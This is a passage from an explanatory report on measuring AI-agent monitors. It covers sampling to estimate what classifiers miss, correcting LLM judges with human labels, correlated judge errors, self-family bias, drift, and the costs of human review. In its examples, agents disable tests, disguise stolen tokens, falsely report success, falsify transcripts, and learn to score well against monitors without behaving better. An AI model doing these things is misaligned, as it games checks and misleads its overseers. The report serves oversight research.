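An organisation can divide the unflagged transcripts into score bands, called strata, and sample the bands at different rates. Each harmful transcript that people find then counts for as many transcripts as it represents, which is the size of its band divided by the number read from it. In this invented example, readers again have time for 3,000 transcripts:

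| Score band | Unflagged transcripts | Read | Found harmful | Weight of each | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 16,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 160 |
| Far below | 980,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 490 | 490 |
| Total | 996,000 | 3,000 | 11 | | 650 |

With 300 confirmed cases among the flags, the classifier caught about 300 of 950, or 32%. Ignoring the weights would give an estimate of 11/3,000 of 996,000, or about 3,650 missed transcripts, more than five times too high. A simple random sample would have included only about 48 transcripts from the upper band, probably none of them harmful.

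The estimate for the upper band is fairly good, and the organisation could use it to judge whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile. The estimate for the lower band is very uncertain, since finding one harmful transcript in 2,000 is compatible with anything from about a dozen to 2,700 in the whole band. Reading fewer of these transcripts increases that uncertainty. Sampling more heavily near the threshold therefore works well for measuring near misses but poorly for ruling out harm that the classifier does not recognise at all.

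Weighting a sample can also greatly change the estimated miss rate. Mohl and colleagues built language-model classifiers to find flaws in tests of AI agents, such as unclear instructions about the format of an answer. People checked 163 of 895 transcripts for this flaw, sampling flagged transcripts at a higher rate, and found it in 20. The GPT-5.4 classifier had flagged 14 of the 20, which would suggest a miss rate of 30%. But the six it missed came from the large unflagged group, where each sampled transcript represented more of the total. After weighting, the estimated miss rate was 75%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 87%.

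Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a classifier's risk score. A small constant added to the score gives every item some chance, because weighting cannot correct for items that the sample could never include. With the same number of labels, this sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

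Favouring risky items too strongly when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using the risk score to set each item's chance of selection made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but using the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself did. A few low-score items then carried very large weights, so the result depended largely on whether the sample included them. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate, the estimate became less precise but stayed correct on average. An organisation can therefore use a mediocre classifier to choose the sample, as long as it records every item's chance of selection.

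*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also recommends looking at cases near a threshold, cases with extreme scores, and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Reading these cases helps reviewers discover new problems. But if reviewers pick the cases by hand, they cannot estimate how common those problems are, because each case's chance of being selected is unknown.

### Correcting the machine's ratings with a small human sample

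When the behaviour is common enough to appear regularly in a few hundred cases, people and a language model can estimate its rate together. In prediction-powered inference, the model rates a large random set, people and the model both rate a smaller one, and the average difference between them corrects the model's result:

corrected rate = machine's rate on the large set + (human rate − machine's rate on the shared set)

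Suppose an LLM judge rates 12% of 10,000 outputs unsafe. On a separate 400 outputs from the same source, it rates 11% unsafe and people rate 14% unsafe. The judge's rate is three percentage points too low on these 400 outputs, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 12% + 3% = 15%. The judge may be wrong about many individual outputs, and the correction does not show which ones.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate, which can be written as:

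variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*d* − *b*²)/*m*

Here *p* is the judge's unsafe rate, *n* the size of the large set, *m* the size of the shared set, *d* the share of cases on which people and the judge disagree, and *b* the average difference between them. Suppose they disagree on 28 of the 400 outputs, or 7%, and that people rated 20 of those unsafe and the judge rated the other 8 unsafe. The standard error is then about 1.35 percentage points, for a 95% interval of roughly 12.3% to 17.7%. The 400 human ratings alone would give an estimate of 14%, with a wider interval of 10.6% to 17.4%.

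About 94% of the variance in this example comes from the shared set. Having the judge rate 100,000 outputs instead of 10,000 would narrow the interval only from ±2.7 points to ±2.6, while doubling the human ratings to 800 would narrow it to ±1.9. Fewer disagreements would also help, but consistent judge errors in the same direction matter little because the correction removes a constant error.

If disagreement exceeded about 12% here, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human ratings alone. With a large enough sample, a refinement called PPI++ avoids this by weighting the judge's contribution. It starts with the human rate of 14% and adds a fraction of the one-point difference between the judge's rates on the two sets. For these figures, the best fraction is about 0.73, which gives an estimate of 14.7%.

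*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites research in which prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than human ratings alone when there were very few labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15. Even 400 labels are too few when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.03%, a shared set of that size would probably contain no harmful cases, so the correction would contain no information about misses.

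The shared set must also be a random sample or have known weights. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume that earlier results do not influence which cases people rate. An organisation that took its 400 cases from the review queue would learn how the judge errs on flagged cases and wrongly apply that correction to everything else.

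### How many human reviews are needed

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this kind of correction into a method for planning a study. In the first stage, a language model rates every item. In the second, people rate a random subset, and the human ratings remain the quantity that the study estimates. The planner begins with *T*, the number of human ratings that would give enough precision without a model. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human reviews needed:

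human reviews = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*T* − *R*²)

*N* is the number of items the model rates, and *R*² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. With a target *T* of 200 and an *R*² of 0.70, a study needs 65 human reviews if the model rates 2,000 items and about 93 if it rates 400. The requirement never falls below *T*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 in this case, no matter how many items the model rates.

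The planner must estimate *R*² from a pilot study, and an estimate that is too high leads to too few reviews. If *R*² were actually 0.50, the 65 reviews would give the precision of about 126 human ratings instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of *R*².

People should review more of the kinds of item on which the model predicts human ratings poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the model's predictions have an *R*² of 0.8 on half of 1,000 items and 0.3 on the other half. The most efficient design needs 94 reviews, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Kim contrasts this with a design that needs 195, but that design puts most of the reviews where the model is already reliable. Sampling both halves equally would need about 101 reviews, so the realistic saving is only 7%. Even with *R*² values of 0.8 and 0.1, Kim found a saving of at most 12.9%. An organisation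 that doesn't know where its model is weak therefore loses little by sampling evenly.

### Why agreement does not justify replacing people

Developers often compare a judge with people on a set of examples, report high agreement, and then use the judge alone. In the example of the 400 outputs, the judge agreed with people on 93% but missed 20 of the 56 outputs that people rated unsafe. *R*² was only about 0.47, so by Kim's formula, even unlimited machine ratings would replace less than half of the human reviews.

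Agreement with human reviewers becomes a less useful measure of a classifier as the harm gets rarer, because even a classifier that never flagged anything would agree with them on nearly every case. The GPT-5.4 classifier that missed about 75% of the format flaws was right on 93% of transcripts overall.

Agreement also doesn't show the direction of the errors. If 28 disagreements in 400 cases split evenly, the judge's overall unsafe rate is correct, but if people rated all 28 unsafe and the judge rated them safe, its rate is seven points too low. A single average can also leave out large differences between kinds of case. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models, measured by a form of kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

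Agreement among several models does not solve the problem. Chang and Zhang show that if the models' judgements all depend on the same incomplete representation of a case, adding models cannot reduce the error below a certain level. The models' outputs also look the same whether the consensus is right or wrong. Ten models that all accept an agent's false report of success provide little more evidence than one.

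A judge can still be useful when it agrees only modestly with human reviewers, because the correction uses whatever predictive value its ratings have. Humans should keep reviewing a small random sample for as long as the judge is in use, because a one-off comparison cannot detect later changes in the agents or the judge. Reviewers can use the continuing sample to correct the estimate and detect changes in the judge's errors.

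### When the human labels disagree or are wrong

Both Kim's method and prediction-powered inference treat the human rating as correct. If people missed 20% of unsafe outputs and raised no false alarms, the corrected estimate of 15% in the example should have been about 19%. More ratings of the same quality would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

When harm is rare, false alarms by the labeller distort the estimate more than misses do. Dobi and colleagues consider a case where 0.1% of content breaks a rule. A labeller with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would report 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. In a weighted sample, one item wrongly labelled harmful can add hundreds of false cases to the estimate, so a second person should check every item labelled harmful. Pinterest has experts recheck the violations that most affect the estimate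 before it accepts a sudden rise as real.

Some apparent errors by an LLM judge come from the reference labels. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested LLM judges on answers based on source documents. Some answers repeated a planted false claim. The labels recorded only whether an answer repeated that claim, but the judges were looking for any error. People reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer without the planted claim. They confirmed no false alarms: 22 answers contained some other error, two had the wrong label, and one was unclear.

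The human reader can also misapply the rules. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked three judges and disagreed with one verdict because they had dismissed certain file edits as unimportant, although the written definition covered any file edit. The check used only ten cases per judge, including three that the judge had cleared. Finding no harm in three cleared cases cannot rule out a harm rate as high as 60% among all cleared cases, so a check of this size can expose unclear definitions but provides almost no information about the miss rate.

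Rechecking only the cases where the judge and the human raters disagree biases the results towards the judge, because corrections in its favour raise its measured accuracy while errors it shares with the raters go uncorrected. Adjudicators should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, without seeing who gave which rating. Raters should label cases without seeing the judge's verdict, as they did in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). Mohl and colleagues' graders could see the classifiers' outputs when they labelled the final test set, which may have made the classifiers look more accurate than they were.

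Careful readers may also disagree because the rule is unclear or the transcript is missing a fact. A majority vote then produces a label but does not remove the uncertainty. It is more informative to resolve the cases that can be resolved, by rewriting the rule or asking the engineer what the agent was allowed to do, and to report a range for the rest. Suppose two people rate the 400 shared outputs, and both rate 48 unsafe while only one rates another 16 unsafe. The human rate is 12% if only the 48 are counted and 16% if all 64 are, and the corrected estimates are 13% and 17%. This four-point gap comes from the definition of "unsafe", so reading more outputs will not close it.

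## What changes when the classifier is trained

When people mislabel cases, they distort any estimate of what a classifier misses. The damage lasts longer if developers also train the classifier on those labels, because it then repeats the labellers' errors on new cases.

A fixed rule, such as one that flags every command that writes outside the project directory, applies the same test until someone edits it. Anyone can read the rule to find out why it flagged a case. A trained classifier has no written test. Developers give it labelled examples, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. It may rely on features other than the ones the labellers had in mind. For example, if most of the labelled password leaks involved one brand of cloud software, the classifier may flag that software instead of leaks.

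Prompting a language model falls between writing rules and training a classifier. The rule writer states a policy in words and can change it in minutes. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small content moderation model trained on contradictory policies so that it would follow whichever policy it received. The model matched or exceeded the accuracy of much larger models on several kinds of harmful content, and moderators can change its policy without retraining it.

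Changing an LLM judge's criteria does not always change its verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. The judge should have reversed every verdict, but it did so for only 16.8% of the pairs with answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from LLaMA. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may come from faulty reversals. Still, anyone who rewrites a judge's prompt should test it on cases where the new wording should change the verdict.

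### Labels that are wrong or out of date

Consistent labelling errors do more harm than random ones. Suppose labellers miss, at random, one in five sessions in which an agent disables a test. With enough examples, a classifier would learn to give such sessions about an 80% chance of being harmful, and would still flag them at a threshold of 50%. But if labellers always excuse a disabled test when the agent explains it politely, the classifier will learn to excuse it too, and more labels from the same people would reinforce the error.

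Using a language model as the labeller is cheap but can produce huge numbers of consistent errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to label 1.25 million comments on news articles. Haiku agreed poorly with the reference labels (kappa = 0.25), missing 35% of the toxic comments and flagging 19% of the others. These rates imply that the reference labels contradict nearly four in five of Haiku's "toxic" labels, so a classifier trained on Haiku's labels would learn to recognize toxicity mostly from false positives.

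Labellers also change their minds about what they are looking for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automated checks for a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Some practitioners added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two practitioners at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One of them also twice failed an answer that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

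Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for practitioners changing their criteria as they review outputs. They doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because the criteria depended on the outputs the practitioners saw. A new agent that fails in different ways could therefore start it again. A classifier trained on labels from before and after such a change learns an unintended mixture of two rules.

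An organisation can detect criteria drift by slipping old cases back into the queue unmarked. The criterion has probably moved if a labeller's new verdicts differ from the old ones mostly in one direction, while differences in both directions probably mean the labeller is just inconsistent. When the criterion has moved, people have to relabel the affected cases under the current rule, and an adjudicator has to settle the borderline ones. Recording which version of the rule each label followed makes the affected cases much easier to find.

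Some evidence suggests that these remedies help. Labellers in Gao and colleagues' study agreed much more after discussing their disagreements, though people can agree and still be wrong. Shankar and colleagues compared a fully automatic system with one in which a person chose the criteria. On product descriptions, the person's criteria raised the share of bad outputs caught from 49% to 73%, with about the same rate of false alarms. On medical summaries, both systems caught 33%. The researchers chose the criteria themselves and had graded the outputs, so other users might gain less.

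### Harm that reviewers never see

A classifier also affects which cases humans label. Suppose agents disable tests 100 times and disguise stolen access tokens 100 times, and the classifier catches 90 of the disabled tests but only 10 of the disguised tokens. Even if reviewers judge every flag correctly, their records will show nine times as many disabled tests as disguised tokens. A manager who relied on these records would put most of the effort into the problem the classifier already handles well.

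Retraining on the records can preserve this gap or widen it. Developers also need examples of harmless sessions, and the easiest source is the many sessions that nobody flagged. These include 10 with disabled tests and 90 with disguised tokens, which would enter the training data as harmless. If the classifier cannot distinguish the 10 token cases marked harmful from the 90 marked harmless, it will give each a 10% chance of being harmful, and with a threshold of 50% it would catch none of them. Leaving out the unflagged sessions would avoid the false labels, but the classifier would have only 10 examples of disguised tokens, probably the most obvious ones.

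The reviewed cases are also an unfair test set for comparing the current classifier with a replacement, because they include none of the harm the current one missed. Suppose a replacement has the opposite strengths and catches 10% of disabled tests and 90% of disguised tokens. It would catch as much harm overall as the current classifier, but only about 18% of the harmful cases in this test set, so the organisation would probably reject it.

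*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) describes video moderators who mark the segments that break a rule, which gives developers labels for retraining the classifier. When moderators marked nothing, developers could treat the video only as a weak example of harmless content, because it might contain a violation in a part nobody had watched. The team then added a button for rejecting the classifier's suggestions, which produced reliable harmless labels. The button helps with false alarms, but it doesn't reveal violations in unwatched segments, because moderators can reject only what the classifier has suggested.

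The clearest sign of this effect is that flagged cases contain a different mix of harms from cases found in other ways, such as through complaints or random sampling. In the example, a random tenth of the unflagged sessions would contain, on average, one disabled test and nine disguised tokens. Counting each ten times restores the even split. When harm is rare, this requires reading a large number of sessions, as explained in the previous section.

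Random sampling reliably corrects the records but may not correct the classifier. Nine more examples of disguised tokens may be too few to learn from, or the transcripts may lack the evidence needed to recognise them. In either case, people may have to search specifically for more examples, as METR had to at OpenAI after its general search for deception missed the falsified transcripts.

### Two similar models as two checks

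Adding a second classifier seems an obvious way to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 8% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, both will miss the same case only 0.64% of the time. If their errors have a correlation *ρ*, and each has an error rate *e*, the formula becomes:

chance that both err = *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

With a correlation of 0.56, both classifiers miss the same 4.8% of harmful cases. The second classifier misses about 60% of the cases that the first misses.

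Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of this size among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. The models judged which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

The same researchers express the loss as the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally precise. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, this number is:

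*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Other researchers have used this formula on larger panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product information for online shops.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
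|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, 3 frontier models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 5 small models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli, 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. An organisation that accepted unanimous verdicts without review would therefore miss some of its worst errors.

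Models probably share errors partly because developers train them on similar data in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, two models were more likely to make the same mistake when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. This was also true of accurate models, even from different companies. Better judges may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

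The benefit of choosing a judge from another model family is less clear. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so a new family added more than a new prompt. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier models from different companies as between three Gemini models. Only a mixture of frontier models and much smaller ones had nearly independent errors, with a correlation of 0.07.

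This independence did not always make the panel more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 models was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models, because the smaller models were often wrong. On a safety dataset where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better (71.3% versus 68.0%). Adding weaker but different judges seems most useful where the best judges are unreliable.

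A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for the majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but nobody could tell which one without knowing the answer. More elaborate voting methods help little. The established methods Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

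People are a more promising source of independent errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas typical figures for human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. But the human figures only compare people with one another, and people can still make the same mistakes as a model. In Anthropic's approval study, for example, the testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

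#### Judges that favour their own family

Judges also tend to favour answers from models related to them, but this bias is easy to measure wrongly. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of models judge one another's answers. When bias was measured simply by how much more a judge favoured its own family than the others, the Qwen judge looked very biased and the Yi judge looked unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

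The researchers then compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Support from the family's own judge was therefore about 7.6 percentage points higher in both cases, and this advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across all four families. Familiar wording may explain much of the advantage, since text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict.

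*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the judges' bias towards their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but almost none in older Claude models, and it found that Llama 3 8B had a bias against its own answers. These studies compared the quality of answers, so it is uncertain whether a judge would also excuse misconduct by a related agent. This matters to developers that use their own models to monitor their own agents.

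To test whether a judge favours its own model family, people have to label transcripts from several agent families without seeing any judge's verdict. If the judge misses more of the harm people found in its own family's transcripts than in others, and judges from other families do not show the same pattern, it probably favours its own family. The same labels show which errors two judges share. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models that evaluate other models can come to agree with one another while drifting away from human judgement, which comparing the models only with each other would not reveal.

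These labels measure the problem but do not fix it. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples per dataset to choose the best way to combine the judges' votes. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, this method chose an ordinary majority vote every time. The labels are probably more useful for deciding which cases need human review.

### When the agent, the judge or the prompt changes

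A new judge or prompt can make a tuned threshold unsuitable, just as a new agent can. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals.

| Update | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% |
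| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient, but 93% of scores were identical | 59% |

Some of this turnover is noise, because a judge can give the same proposal different scores on different runs. The Mistral failure was much more serious. The new version still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal and could list the proposal's defects, but it gave almost every proposal the same score. A reviewer who read only the explanations might not have noticed. The same update did not cause this failure on code reviews, so test results on one kind of material are a poor guide to how a judge will perform on another.

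Even a modest shift in scores can do harm while seeming to improve the pipeline. In the earlier example, 100 of 50,000 actions a day are harmful, and the classifier misses 20 of them and raises 1,000 flags. Suppose an update lowers every suspicion score by 0.33 standard deviations and the threshold stays the same. Under the bell curves assumed in that example, the classifier would raise only about 460 flags and miss about 30 harmful actions. Precision would rise from 8% to 15%. Reviewers would see a shorter queue with fewer false alarms, but they couldn't tell from the queue that the classifier was missing more harmful actions.

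Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the scores have shifted but rank the cases in the same order, developers can recalibrate them. If the order has changed, developers have to score the cases again, because two cases with the same old score may now have different ones. If the scores have collapsed to a single value, developers should not use the new judge. Developers can tell which change has happened by making about 200 calls to the judges on a set of reference cases. This test correctly identified the change in two later updates, an encouraging result from a small sample.

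When scores change, a team may not know whether the agent or the judge is responsible. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) solves this with a frozen test set of cases that people labelled before monitoring began. The current judge rescores cases from this set at regular intervals. Since the cases never change, a new gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. The method attributes the change to the judge if an alarm from the frozen set comes before an alarm about the agent or soon after it.

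Li tested this method on two real changes. It detected a switch from one version of Gemini to another in all 60 runs, and correctly identified a stricter prompt as the cause in 110 of the 120 runs where the new prompt had distorted the monitoring. A common alternative, which repeats a standard significance test after every new result, raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because the small chance of a false alarm on each test added up over many tests.

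When the judge and the agent change at about the same time, the frozen test set method attributes the change only to the judge, so people still have to examine the agent. The test cases also become less representative as agents find new ways to misbehave, so people must keep labeling new ones. An agent trained to score well with a learned monitor can come to score well without behaving any better.

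The organisation also needs a rule for acting on the result. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises researchers to rerun a frozen set after any change to the model, and to pause if kappa has moved by 0.05 or more. But chance alone can move kappa that much on a small set. With 200 cases, 90% agreement and 50% agreement expected by chance, kappa has a standard error of about 0.04.

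An update to the classifier can also make reviewers' habits unreliable. A reviewer who has learned that alerts about network access are nearly always false will probably keep closing them quickly even after an update makes them accurate. Telling reviewers about each update, and having them judge a batch of new cases without seeing the classifier's verdict, would give them a chance to relearn which flags to trust. This precaution seems sensible, but its benefit is unproven.

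### Retraining on reviewers' corrections

Reviewers correct the judge as part of their normal work, so their corrections look like free training data. But they do not always improve the judge. Let *e* be the judge's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of its correct verdicts that they wrongly overturn. The corrected labels are more accurate than the judge's own only if:

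*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose reviewers correct half of the judge's errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct verdicts. For every 1,000 cases:

| Judge's error rate | Judge's errors | Errors corrected | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong labels after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | about 20 | about 30 |

These reviewers help a weak judge a great deal, but once its error rate falls below about 3.8%, they add more errors than they remove. Retraining could therefore improve the judge for several rounds and then start to make it worse, even though the reviewers are just as careful as before.

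The corrections also tend to stay close to the judge's verdicts. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Their majority vote confirmed 40% of GPT-4's labels when people worked alone, and 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions first. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

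Labels that people assign after seeing a model's suggestions also make the model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using F1, which combines precision with the share of correct labels found and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels people had assigned alone and 0.79 against labels they had assigned after seeing its suggestions. Retraining on the second set would mostly teach the model to reproduce its own suggestions, and testing it on similar labels would make it appear to work.

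The themes were subjective, so some of the suggestions may have been improvements, and experts might have resisted them more. But confidence and agreement, the usual signs of quality, would not have exposed the problem. People who saw suggestions felt more confident, and when the suggestions were already highlighted, all five labellers agreed on 38% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 8% without help. Dietz argues that such errors compound when developers use the labels to train a judge.

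The remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's, at least on cases meant for training. This need not take longer. In Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

*Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) studied classifiers that developers periodically retrain on feedback from a team of users. Feedback from unreliable users made the classifier worse, while identifying those users and discarding their feedback improved it. But an organisation that judges reviewers' reliability by how often they disagree with the classifier might discard feedback from the only people who notice its blind spots. It is safer to score reviewers on cases that adjudicators have settled independently.

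Even independent labels from reliable reviewers come mostly from flagged cases, so the training data also needs a random sample of unflagged cases. Before replacing the old classifier, developers should test both versions on human-labelled cases that neither has trained on, and report the results for each kind of harm separately. If the retrained version caught 95 of the 100 disabled tests but only 5 of the 100 disguised tokens, its overall miss rate would still be 50%, which would hide the difference between the two.

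## Testing whether the human role is meaningful

Reviewers' corrections can make a pipeline's decisions worse, and they can also make a classifier worse if developers train on them. An organisation therefore has to decide what human review is for, then test whether it helps. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers call for human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. They also found no shared measures of how well oversight works.

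### What a human step may be for

A pipeline may include a human reviewer to catch the machine's errors, make value judgments, bear responsibility for the result, or give the affected person a hearing. Each purpose requires different things of the reviewer.

| Purpose | What the person needs | Evidence that the step works |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Time, skill, and evidence beyond the machine's own account | Fewer or less costly errors than without the step |
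| Supplying values | Standing to choose, and an understanding of the consequences | Choices that the people concerned still endorse after reflection |
| Bearing responsibility | Control over whatever caused the harm, including thresholds and staffing | Decisions to stop that held under pressure |
| Giving a hearing | The affected person's side of the story, and power to reverse the decision | Reversals that came soon enough to help |

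An engineer who decides whether an agent may disable a test is making a value judgment, which requires no debugging skill. Someone who signs off on the merged change takes responsibility for it, but can fairly be held responsible only for what they could have known and prevented. A hearing needs information that the file lacks, such as a driver's explanation for a run of poor ratings, so having a second employee reread the same file does not count as one.

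Whatever the purpose of the review, the human reviewer also needs some independence. Someone checking for errors has to judge the case without being influenced by the machine's verdict, and someone hearing a complaint should not be reviewing their own decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. Approval prompts break this rule by design, because the user who answers them is also waiting for the task to finish.

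A human review step that fails at one purpose can still succeed at another. For example, reviewers who catch few errors may still give people a fair hearing. But if an organisation names the purpose only after seeing the results, almost any step will look worthwhile.

### When corrections are worth the mistakes

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers check every decision, fix 14 of the errors, and wrongly overturn 0.5% of the 9,900 correct decisions, or about 50. The review increases the number of wrong decisions from 100 to about 136.

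The step can still pay if the errors that reviewers fix are costlier than the ones they introduce. The earlier condition for useful corrections compared *ec*, the share of all decisions that reviewers put right, with (1 − *e*)*w*, the share that they wrongly overturn. With *D* for the cost of a missed error, *W* for the cost of a wrong override and *r* for the cost of one review, the step pays when:

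*ecD* > (1 − *e*)*wW* + *r*

If reviewing took no time or money, a missed error would have to do about 3.5 times as much harm as a wrong override (49.5/14) for review to be worthwhile. That ratio is plausible for an approver who can only refuse actions, since a wrong refusal delays harmless work while a missed error may destroy a database. It is much less plausible for a reviewer who can also overrule the machine's blocks, because wrongly overruling a block lets a harmful action through.

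The review step must also save more than it costs. The costs used earlier for setting thresholds were $1,000 for a harmful action, $50 for a wrong block and $60 an hour for the reviewer. At those rates, the 14 corrections save $14,000 and the wrong overrides cost about $2,500, which leaves roughly $1.15 to spend on each of the 10,000 reviews. The step therefore saves money only if a review takes less than about 70 seconds. Six-minute reviews would have to fix about 62 of the 100 errors to break even.

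As with retraining, the same reviewers become harder to justify as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Right decisions overturned | Errors after review | Break-even cost of a missed error, in wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 140 | 45 | 905 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 14 | about 50 | about 136 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.4 | about 50 | about 59 | 36 |

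So an organisation that introduced human review because its classifier was poor may keep the review long after it has started to do harm. The table assumes that reviewers overturn correct decisions at the same rate however accurate the classifier is. If they learned to trust a better classifier, they would overturn fewer correct decisions, but they would probably fix fewer errors too.

### Measuring what reviewers do

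#### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known bad case placed in the queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Mitchell and colleagues call such cases canaries, and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Seeding gives a direct estimate of *c*, the share of errors that reviewers fix. Without it, somebody would have to search thousands of ordinary decisions for the errors that reviewers missed.

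Suppose the organisation mixes 50 seeded errors with the 10,000 decisions and reviewers catch seven. The catch rate is 14%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 7% to 26%. For review to prevent as much harm as it causes, a missed error would have to be seven times as harmful as a wrong override at the lower end of that interval, and about twice as harmful at the upper end. Fifty seeded errors are therefore enough to reveal a very weak review step, but often too few to determine whether it prevents more harm than it causes. Results for individual reviewers are even less certain, since a reviewer who catches eight seeded errors out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

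The seeds should resemble real errors, ideally past ones that experts have already settled, because obvious fakes make reviewers look better than they are. They should also be rare, since reviewers would be more alert than usual if one case in ten were a seed. Software has to intercept each seed, so that a missed one does no damage, and keep it out of the classifier's training data. The queue also needs some known good cases that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

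Seeds can include only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to judge performance. They add that it is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reviewers whose pay depended on catching seeds would learn to recognize seeds rather than errors in general.

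#### Override rates

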